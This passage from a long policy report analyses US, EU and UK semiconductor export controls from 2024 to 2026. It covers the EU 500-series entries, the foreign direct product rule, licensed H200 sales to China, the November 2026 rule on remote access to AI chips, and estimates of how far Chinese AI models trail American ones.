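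A common EU entry closes that gap, but the Commission needed a legal basis for adding one. Its power to amend the common list is tied to international commitments, and Russia was blocking the usual source of these. According to the third recital of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted "further commitments" to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these like any other international commitments and added the items to the list.

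The wording is a little stretched, because Cyprus is in the EU but not in the Arrangement, and the Arrangement as a whole had agreed to none of these items. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the items as responses to risks on which the regimes could not reach unanimity but which EU members endorsed. A critic could reasonably question whether 27 governments can create an international commitment by telling the Commission that they have one.

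The regulation took effect on 15 November 2025. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says this was the first time the EU list included items not agreed in the regimes. These items carry numbers in a "500" series. In 3B501, for example, the 3 stands for electronics, the B for production equipment, and the 501 distinguishes the entry from the older 3B001.

The chip-making additions include lithography and etching machines, as well as equipment for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time. They also include EUV masks and pellicles, the thin membranes that keep dust off a mask. In computing, the EU added quantum computers and some high-performance field-programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. It also added equipment that quantum computers depend on, such as cryogenic cooling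 systems and machines for testing wafers at very low temperatures. These additions cover much of the supply chain, so a company trying to build its own advanced tools may also need a licence for the parts and materials.

A year later the Commission extended the series with Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026. According to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide by the export-control software maker AEB, entry 3B501 now also covers equipment for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, for EUV lithography and masks, and for cleaning wafers one at a time. Chipmakers are adopting the two metals for the smallest wiring, where copper works less well. EUV exposure machines were already controlled because of their wavelength, so the new EUV wording presumably covers related equipment.

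Entry 3A501, for electronic components, now covers more integrated circuits. The Brussels Times mentions advanced computing chips "that incorporate one or more digital processing units". The American entry for AI chips uses similar wording, so the EU may now require a licence for some of the processors that the United States restricts. The number depends on the performance limits.

### The United Kingdom's parallel changes

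The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so it has to make each change separately. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*, another law firm's note, describes the British changes as parallel to the first 500 series. In October 2026, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* announced the next round. Ministers planned to put regulations before Parliament in November and bring them into force in early December.

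According to the notice, some of the changes implement what the regimes agreed in 2025. Others, on chip-making equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, come from Britain's "wider international commitments to strengthen export controls for national security purposes". Like the EU recital, the notice refers to commitments made outside the Arrangement's formal decisions and does not name the other parties.

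### The foreign direct product rule and its exemptions

Washington can also bring foreign exports into line with its own controls without other governments changing their lists. Under the foreign direct product rule, a machine made abroad can need an American licence if its maker used American technology or if it contains a chip made with such technology. Nearly every modern machine contains chips, so the rule can cover almost any chip-making tool.

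In December 2024, in the same package that restricted high-bandwidth memory, the United States extended the rule to foreign chip-making equipment. It exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but again not South Korea. ASML therefore answers mainly to the Dutch government for machines it ships from the Netherlands, unless they fall under American control in some other way.

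The exemption leaves a gap wherever an ally's controls are weaker than the American ones. An American toolmaker may have to refuse a Chinese customer that a Dutch or Japanese competitor is free to supply. Under the MATCH Act, the bill on immersion lithography machines, allies that did not close such gaps in time could lose the exemption. According to IO+, the bill could affect Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron as well as ASML.

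Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarizes POLITICO's reporting. Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has its own interest because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German.

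The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, defended the existing controls as effective and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). His statement addresses only part of the American complaint, because much of CNAS's objection was to the lawful sale of older machines. His general assurance also does little to rule out the transfers between Chinese factories that CNAS feared.

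The United States has begun to threaten governments as well as companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule on AI chips, warns that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export control system. The 2024 licence exception had instead rewarded governments for adopting American controls.

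### The two routes compared

| | Matching national lists | Foreign direct product rule |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Exports from states that adopt the entry, usually to all destinations | Goods made abroad with US technology, for buyers or destinations that Washington chooses |
| Speed | 21 months from France's measure to the EU-wide list | Can take effect on publication |
| Legal basis | Each state's own law, or EU law | US law applied to foreign companies |
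| Allied consent | Required | Not required |

Coordinated national lists are only moderately faster than the Arrangement, at least for the EU as a whole. A Wassenaar entry can take up to three years. France acted on 2 February 2024, and the common EU list followed about 21 months later, on 15 November 2025. Most of those 21 months went on reaching agreement, and the new entries were in force within six months of the member states notifying the Commission of their commitments. The second round should have been easier because the legal method already existed.

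Matching lists also do not automatically extend to countries outside the Arrangement. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted lists similar to Wassenaar's, but a country that copies the Wassenaar list does not get the entries that exist only in Europe, Japan and the United States. Someone has to persuade it to add them. Japan's trade ministry suggested in April 2024 that it might cooperate with non-members such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines. The American rule of November 2026 was stricter with two of those countries, requiring licences to send advanced AI chips to Singapore and Malaysia.

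The foreign direct product rule avoids these delays, but it depends on foreign companies still needing American technology, and each use gives them a reason to design their products without it. That would be slow and expensive for a company like ASML, so the threat of applying the rule is credible for now. The rule is also harder to enforce without the local government's help, since American officials cannot inspect a Dutch factory or stop a shipment at Rotterdam on their own. Probably the greatest advantage of national controls is that allied customs and licensing services help enforce them.

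Piecemeal controls burden companies. The Confederation of Finnish Industries complained that deadlock at Wassenaar had led to more unilateral, unharmonised decisions, even within the EU. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said small firms struggled with conflicting national rules. The 500 series should reduce the problem inside the EU, though exporters still have to compare its entries with the American ones.

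### Did the partners adopt the American aim?

A government can copy an entry from the American control list without sharing the aim of keeping China as far behind as possible. Partners have mostly cited the failure of the Arrangement as their reason. CSIS quotes Britain as wanting to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system" and Japan as wanting to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement". Norway argued that a control works only if many countries introduce it, because buyers otherwise go elsewhere. The EU regulation refers to compliance with international security commitments. A government that wanted only to keep certain tools out of weapons programmes could give all of these reasons too.

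European supporters also wanted to protect themselves from pressure. Holland High Tech notes that the Dutch government had restricted ASML's exports under American pressure, and says a common list should keep member states from facing such pressure alone. On that account, the 500 series serves partly to give Europe more control over its own decisions, including decisions to restrict less than Washington wants.

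Official reasons are weak evidence by themselves, since diplomats who want to hold China back have good reason not to say so. How governments apply the list entries is better evidence. Allies following a largest-lead policy would probably refuse most licences for advanced Chinese factories and extend their controls to older equipment. The Dutch government refused to renew ASML's licence to sell an EUV machine to China, so it has been willing to protect a very long lead in at least one tool. But it has insisted on judging applications individually and opposes the bill that would add the older immersion machines to the controls.

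Part of that resistance is about who sets the limits. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Šefčovič offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". An ally might accept tighter limits that it had helped to negotiate. Still, no partner government quoted here has said it wants the largest possible lead, and their practice fits a narrower policy of restricting the most advanced tools and selling the rest. The matching lists have given Washington broad agreement on which items need a licence, but each government still decides how often to grant one.

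## AI chips for China in 2025 and 2026: selling older models and restricting remote use

In January 2026 the United States opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, an AI chip with nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, the best chip Nvidia had been selling there. Ten months later it put restrictions on Chinese companies renting such chips in other countries. The first decision gave up part of the nominal lead that the largest-lead policy had produced. The second follows almost inevitably from that policy, because a company that rents computing power doesn't need to import the chips.

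### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the October 2023 export limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China by requiring a licence. The administration reversed the decision in July and began issuing licences in August, once Nvidia had agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the chip, according to *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership*, an article from ITIF, a Washington think tank. AMD's MI308 went on sale under the same terms.

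The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal problems with the payment. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids BIS to charge fees for licences. Some former officials objected that Washington, which had previously refused to negotiate with China over national security controls, now seemed to be trading them for money and concessions. Chip design software was another case. BIS restricted its sale to China in May 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms.

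The state of the art barely changed between April and July, so neither a sliding scale nor a policy of keeping the largest possible lead explains these reversals. ITIF complained that nobody could tell whether the administration wanted the controls to win trade concessions, raise revenue or protect American leadership.

China's government resisted the H20's return. It raised security concerns about the chip and effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. In September 2025 it announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust review, which required the company to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Beijing might be using the security complaints to press for better chips. Washington offered a better chip in December 2025, but the timing doesn't prove that the pressure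 led to the offer.

### The terms for the H200

The BIS rule of 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The chip also had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit these limits, as it had designed the H800 and the H20 to fit earlier ones.

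The exporter has to certify several things:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and production for China will not use factory capacity that chips for them would need.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
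- The buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The exporter must also list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or with parent companies there.

The 50 percent cap fills a gap in the 2023 rule, which had no limit on quantity, but it is generous. If American customers have received a million H200s, Chinese customers can receive 500,000. BIS appears to count every unit American customers have ever bought, including those bought when the chip was the best available. The cap also applies separately to each product, such as the H200 and the MI325X.

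BIS said the conditions should ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" those of the United States. That would allow China to draw level, so it is a much weaker aim than the one Jake Sullivan announced in 2022. BIS also wrote of maintaining "technological superiority" in the same rule, so "do not exceed" may not fully describe its aim. But the conditions do more to protect American customers from shortages than to keep China any particular distance behind.

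The new policy covers only chips shipped from the United States, and BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries. A Taiwanese company makes Nvidia's chips, so H200s bound for China travelled through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The constitutional ban on taxing exports may help explain the detour, because a duty on goods entering the country is a tax on imports.

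### What Chinese companies received

By July 2026 Washington had licensed H200 sales to a broader group of Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Beijing was blocking imports until August, when it began to admit the chips case by case. ByteDance and Tencent, two of China's largest internet companies, took the first deliveries.

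American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 H200s, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* specifies that they had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them. Hong Kong is outside the mainland, but American export law treats it as part of China, so the case-by-case policy applies there. A Chinese company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia would face a presumption of denial.

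Sales to China picked up, with Nvidia selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) there in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story. On 17 November, a week after Jensen Huang resigned, interim chief executive Colette Kress announced a halt to these shipments. Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China. In early December 2026, American policy still allowed licences for the H200, but Nvidia was not supplying it to China.

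At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 H200s. Their combined TPP would be about 1.27 billion, equal to about 22,600 B300s, Nvidia's best chip of 2025. One company's full allowance of 100,000 H200s would equal about 28,000 B300s. The estimate from sales could be far off, because the sales may include complete servers or weaker Hopper chips. Even so, one quarter's sales probably gave Chinese companies enough chips for several large training clusters.

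### The dependence argument

On CNBC in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained officials' reasons for selling older chips to China. He said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, and he described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. The H200 is harder to describe as far behind Nvidia's best, since only one newer generation of its chips was on the market in December 2025.

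The argument has a software part and a business part. Developers write much of their AI software with Nvidia's programming tools, so a company that switches to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and retest much of its code. As long as Chinese developers can get Nvidia chips, fewer of them will switch, and Huawei will have fewer users to find faults in its products. ITIF emphasises the business part, which is about scale. Chip companies have very high fixed costs, and those that sell more can spend more on the next generation. Each Nvidia sale in China adds to American research budgets and takes away revenue that a Chinese competitor could have used to grow. Huang made the commercial case more bluntly in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

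The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that allowing H200 sales to China gives the country high-end chips it could not otherwise get, and so helps it develop better frontier models.

The two sides disagree about whether H200 sales displace sales of Huawei chips. If a Chinese company buys an H200 instead of a Huawei chip, Huawei loses a sale and China gains only the difference in quality. But if Huawei already sells every chip it can make, all of the H200's computing power is extra. The second case was closer to the truth in 2026, when a shortage of high-bandwidth memory was limiting Huawei's production and the company had raised its prices sharply. H200 sales might still have forced Huawei to lower its prices and left it with less to invest, but that benefit is modest compared with tens of thousands of additional chips. The dependence argument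 will become stronger if Chinese factories overcome the shortage, because American chips would then compete with Chinese ones.

A second difficulty is that a seller can create dependence only if the buyer's government allows it, and China's government blocked or rationed the chips for most of the year after Washington approved them. It had good reason to be wary, because Washington had banned the H20 and allowed it again within about four months, which showed Chinese companies how quickly they could lose an American supplier. The more leverage dependence would give the United States, the more reason China has to avoid it. ITIF accepts that the dependence cannot last forever and claims only that the sales would slow China down.

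The argument that Nvidia needed Chinese revenue to fund its research was weak in 2026. *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2027* reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter, up 110 percent from a year earlier. The Chinese sales were 2.2 percent of that. An open Chinese market would no doubt be worth much more, but Nvidia was not short of money for research without it.

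### Has the sliding scale returned?

Selling older chips to China while Americans buy the new ones looks like the old practice of keeping China a couple of generations behind. There are several ways to measure the gap.

| Distance between the H200 and Nvidia's best chip | December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product generations | 1 (Blackwell) | 2 (Vera Rubin) |
| Years since Nvidia first sold a chip with the H200's TPP | About 3 | About 4 |
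| Ratio of TPP | 3.5 | About 5.7, if the trend continued |

The years in the table are counted from 2022, when the H100 came out, because the H200 has the same TPP and differs mainly in its memory. The last ratio is calculated on the assumption that performance kept doubling every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's chips. For work that depends on memory, the H200 is not as far behind as the table suggests.

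In 2001 two officials described the practice for chip-making equipment as keeping a lead of at least two generations, or three to four years. By November 2026 the H200 was almost exactly that far behind. The gap had grown from one generation to two because Nvidia released a new product while the limit stayed the same, and nobody in the government seems to have chosen that distance.

The January rule also has no mechanism for changing the limit. A chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and must have been on sale in January 2026, so a Blackwell chip above that figure can never qualify under the rule, however old it gets. The administration raised a fixed limit once, from roughly the level of the H20 to somewhat above that of the H200, and one increase alone does not make a sliding scale. But the supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s were also fixed numbers that officials raised one decision at a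 time, and a second increase to admit Blackwell chips would make the current policy clearly resemble the earlier one.

ITIF proposes a real sliding scale. American companies would wait a fixed period, such as 6 or 12 months, before taking Chinese orders for a new chip, and could then sell it to anyone except organisations that threaten national security. Nvidia would no longer spend money designing special chips for China, and officials would no longer have to choose a performance limit. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, a 12-month wait gives a 1.6-fold lead and a 6-month wait a 1.3-fold lead, while the three to four years of the old practice would give a lead of between 4.3 and 7 times. If Nvidia released a new generation every two years, a 12-month wait would leave Chinese companies with chips as good as anyone's half the time. The proposal is therefore much looser than anything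 US officials had in mind in 2001, although ITIF presents it as a revival of the "small yard, high fence".

### Why controls moved from chips to their use

A Chinese company that rents a chip in a data centre abroad sends its data there and gets the results back, so no controlled product enters China. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that the export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore legally train a model on rented chips even if shipping those chips to it was prohibited.

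Such a gap matters more under a largest-lead policy than under a sliding scale. Under the limits of early 2025, a Chinese company could import an H20 or rent a B300 abroad with 23.6 times the TPP. Now that the H200 is on sale, a rented B300 has 3.5 times the TPP of the best chip the company can import. If officials kept China only one year behind, the ratio would be about 1.6, and many companies would not bother to rent. The lower officials set the limit on goods, the more a company gains by renting, so a government that wants the largest lead has to track computing power as well as chips.

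Renting is also easier than smuggling, since the customer needs only a contract and a network connection. The Institute for Security and Technology calls it "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot get the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives much the same reason for the November rule, which it describes as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the term that a presidential order has substituted for "artificial intelligence" in US regulations.)

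### How the November rule works

BIS published the rule on 19 November 2026, and it took effect that day. According to BIS, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

The rule attaches a condition to the chips and does not regulate cloud services directly. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre supplying "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

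"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in aggregate. If one simply adds up the chips, a data centre passes the threshold with 759 H200s or 215 B300s serving such customers. The few thousand H800s on which DeepSeek reportedly trained a model would be well over it. A customer could still do the same work on fewer chips by taking longer. A job that takes two months on 2,000 H200s would take a little over five months on 758, which is just under the threshold.

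Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, describes several provisions that make the rule harder to avoid. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over several sites, because the total covers "linked" data centres that share resources and work as a unit. The duty also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Brazil buys chips for local customers and two years later starts serving a Chinese company above the threshold, it needs a licence then, even if it had no part in the original export. A foreign server maker also cannot avoid the rule by using only a small share of American parts.

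A Chinese company could still rent from several unconnected suppliers that each stay below the threshold. For example, twenty suppliers could provide 700 H200s each, for a total of 14,000 chips. This would work poorly for training one large model but well enough for running finished models or many small experiments. The Morrison Foerster lawyers expect the threshold and the method of calculating totals to be among the main subjects of industry comment.

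Like the others, this threshold is fixed. If performance per chip keeps doubling every 1.43 years, about a dozen of the best chips will together exceed 12 million TPP by the end of 2031, and renting a single rack of equipment would then require a BIS license.

Data centres that already supply Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

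### The exemption for recommender systems

Companies do not need a licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. Companies such as ByteDance, whose main products depend on recommendation, therefore do not have to seek approval for a large part of their ordinary business abroad.

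Restricting remote use is also the clearest case of officials controlling how a chip is used instead of its technical specifications. The same B300 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon, and its data sheet can't show which it is doing. To check, a data centre operator would have to know a good deal about its customers' programs, which customers generally want to keep private. In the 1990s American officials struggled to find out whether a computer in China was serving a civilian buyer or a weapons laboratory, but they could at least ask to see the machine. With remote use they depend on the operator's records and on its willingness to question a paying customer.

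The rule calls for robust checks on who owns each customer. But liability depends on BIS's "knowledge" standard, which, as the Congressional Research Service noted of earlier controls, limits a company's responsibility for how its exports are eventually used. An operator that asks few questions may learn little that obliges it to apply for a license, although BIS has long treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

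### Five countries and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The second part of the rule concerns smuggling and other diversion of the chips themselves. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. US officials were already investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed on suspicion of passing Nvidia chips to China.

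Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. A Malaysian cloud company therefore needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can receive without one. The first part of the rule still applies, however, if the American company rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from its Malaysian site.

BIS also made it harder to have chips made through a third country. When a foundry makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, the foundry must presume that the chip is a controlled AI processor unless it can show otherwise. The new rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer, or its parent company, is based in a country that needs a licence. Without this change, a Chinese company could try to set up a design firm in Singapore, for example, and order AI chips from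 Taiwan through that firm.

The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued on 15 January 2025, days before it left office. The rule would have divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could have traded AI chips freely. Most other countries could have bought them up to a cumulative limit on computing power, set for each company and country, or through data centres that Washington had approved in advance. Exports to China, Russia, North Korea and others would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule would also have restricted Chinese use of cloud services and added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training) to the control list.

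Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the January 2025 rule. That left rented computing largely unrestricted until November 2026. The replacement requires licences for five new countries, while the old rule would have limited more than a hundred. It may still restrict remote use more in practice, because BIS put it into force. BIS also kept two provisions from January 2025: an exception for companies that manufacture computing equipment, and the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, which still applies to shipments to any country.

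### What Moonshot expects, and what industry objects to

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests by British and American government institutes in which the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. According to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres.

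This forecast is some of the most direct evidence that remote access has mattered. If a leading Chinese developer would take twice as long over each model without foreign data centres, the controls on chips alone did not cover much of the computing that China's developers used. The forecast deserves some caution because it reached the press second-hand from a company with an interest in having the rule relaxed. It also assumes a complete loss of access, whereas BIS has promised to consider applications individually and exempts smaller amounts. Moonshot might also find more domestic chips than it now expects.

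The rule is hard to reconcile with the January policy. The United States cannot recover an H200 once it is in a Chinese data centre, while the owner of a rented chip in Thailand can cut the customer off the same day. Renting also keeps Chinese developers on Nvidia's software just as well as buying does. Someone who strongly believed that dependence creates leverage would rather rent chips to China than sell them. The best defence of having both policies is that the H200 was an old chip sold in limited numbers, while rented data centres could offer the newest chips in any number. BIS did not make this argument in the published explanation of either rule's main terms, and different parts of the government appear to have driven the two decisions.

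Morrison Foerster, a law firm with clients in the industry, warned that some changes were unexpected and would have major consequences for a broad range of companies. It also said BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers were "contestable". Those assertions matter to operators who relied on the 2009 opinion, because a claim that they were breaking the rules all along could expose them to penalties. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

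Controls on use can also cover AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The main concern in that case was cyberattacks, but the episode shows that it is much harder to restrict access for particular users than to restrict shipments of chips, which have a known destination.

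### Chip measures before Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, three days before BIS published the H200 rule. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the act would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519.

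The bill would still add to the November rule. BIS requires a licence for chips that someone exports or transfers abroad, which does not cover a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas. The rule therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents computing power inside the United States, and the Institute for Security and Technology describes the bill as aimed at that kind of access. A statute would also give controls on remote use a firmer legal basis than a rule that reinterprets BIS's existing powers. A later administration could choose not to use the authority the law grants, but it could not simply decline to enforce that grant in the way that BIS declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

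Cloud companies would do most of the work. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects them to need better customer checks and records of individual transactions. ITIF opposes requiring chipmakers to build location checks into their products. It argues that foreign buyers would distrust such chips and that Beijing would call the checks a back door. It proposes instead that licences require Chinese buyers to agree to switch on voluntary location checks.

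On 3 December 2026 Congress was still considering adding stricter AI chip controls to the annual defence bill, to which senators had attached the MATCH Act on chip-making equipment. The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026) reports that members wanted the president's agreement first. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

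## Did the controls widen the lead, and what did they cost?

If export controls have set China back by *r* years and the United States by *l* years, the American lead is *r* − *l* years longer than it would have been without them. Nobody can observe *r* or *l*, since each compares the real world with one in which the controls never existed. Researchers can measure the lead at different dates, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to the controls, such as a breakthrough at an American company, so they can't tell from its growth or shrinkage alone whether the controls are working.

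### The manufacturing gap

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), which compares today's controls with CoCom's, reports that by 2025 SMIC was making 5 nm chips while the leading manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, was making 3 nm ones. SMIC used DUV machines and multipatterning, and a much smaller share of its chips worked.

Labels such as "7 nm" are only names, so the lead is better measured in years. TSMC began volume production at 16 nm in 2015, at 7 nm in 2018 and at 5 nm in 2020. SMIC began making 14 nm chips, the same generation as TSMC's 16 nm, in late 2019. It had 7 nm chips in a Huawei phone by 2023 and 5 nm chips by 2025. Judging by these dates, SMIC has stayed four or five years behind TSMC.

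That is further behind than in 2008, when GAO's figures put China about one generation behind. But most of the added lag built up before 2019, while SMIC could still legally buy almost any tool except an EUV machine, so the controls of 2020 and later cannot explain the whole lag. They may still have kept SMIC from catching up. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study of the equipment industry, names SMIC as the customer whose EUV machine Washington persuaded the Dutch to block in 2019. SMIC reached 5 nm without EUV and would probably have got there sooner with it, but how much sooner is a guess.

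### AI chips and total computing power

The effect of the controls is easier to see in AI chips. Without controls, a Chinese developer could buy the same Nvidia chips as an American developer. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's best chip had roughly four times the total processing performance (TPP) of anything a Chinese developer could legally import or buy from Huawei. The controls account for essentially all of that gap, though companies that smuggled or rented better chips faced a smaller one.

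The difference in quantity is larger. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. As a rough comparison, if Nvidia produces 100 units, Huawei produces 4. If Nvidia legally sells 2 of its units to China, close to China's share of its data-centre revenue in the third quarter, Chinese buyers get 6 units of new computing power and the rest of the world gets 98, a ratio of about 16 to 1. If there were no controls and Chinese companies bought a fifth of Nvidia's output, they would get 24 units and the rest of the world would get 80, a ratio of 3.3 to 1.

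The one-fifth figure is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out other chip designers on both sides. Still, the two ratios are close only if Chinese companies would have bought very little from Nvidia even without the controls.

Smuggling does not add much to China's supply of chips. Lind and Mastanduno cite press reports of $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled into China during the second Trump administration. At $30,000 each, that is about 33,000 chips, a third of the number of H200s Washington was prepared to let a single Chinese company buy. Rented chips are harder to count, but judging by Moonshot's forecast, renting probably matters more than smuggling.

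Chinese companies can partly compensate by using larger numbers of weaker chips. An expert quoted by Lind and Mastanduno thought that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That estimate seems too high, because the H800 differs from the H100 mainly in its slower links. Robert Atkinson, a technology analyst, told them that using older chips just takes more money and energy, which Chinese companies are happy to spend. He is right that they are willing, but they also have to find the extra chips, and in 2026 Huawei could not make enough.

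### How far Chinese AI models trail

The gap between American and Chinese AI models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one capability score, then compares when American and Chinese models reached the same score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

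The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used its own tests and got a similar answer. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model nine sets of problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Both CAISI and Epoch AI rely on item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In CAISI's version, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

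p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On CAISI's ability scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, a difference that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. If DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 to be about level with GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

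On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared to lag by only two months. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance, and two of them were not public. On one, which involved translating programs into another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the other, a set of abstract puzzles, they scored 46 and 79. Developers can tune a model for public tests, intentionally or not, so CAISI's estimate deserves more weight.

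Two Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 narrowed the gap. In July, CAISI (2026) found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025. The same month, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of front-end (web page) coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's overall lag on two indexes. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

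| Estimate | Chinese model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best at each date | Epoch's capability index | 7 months on average |
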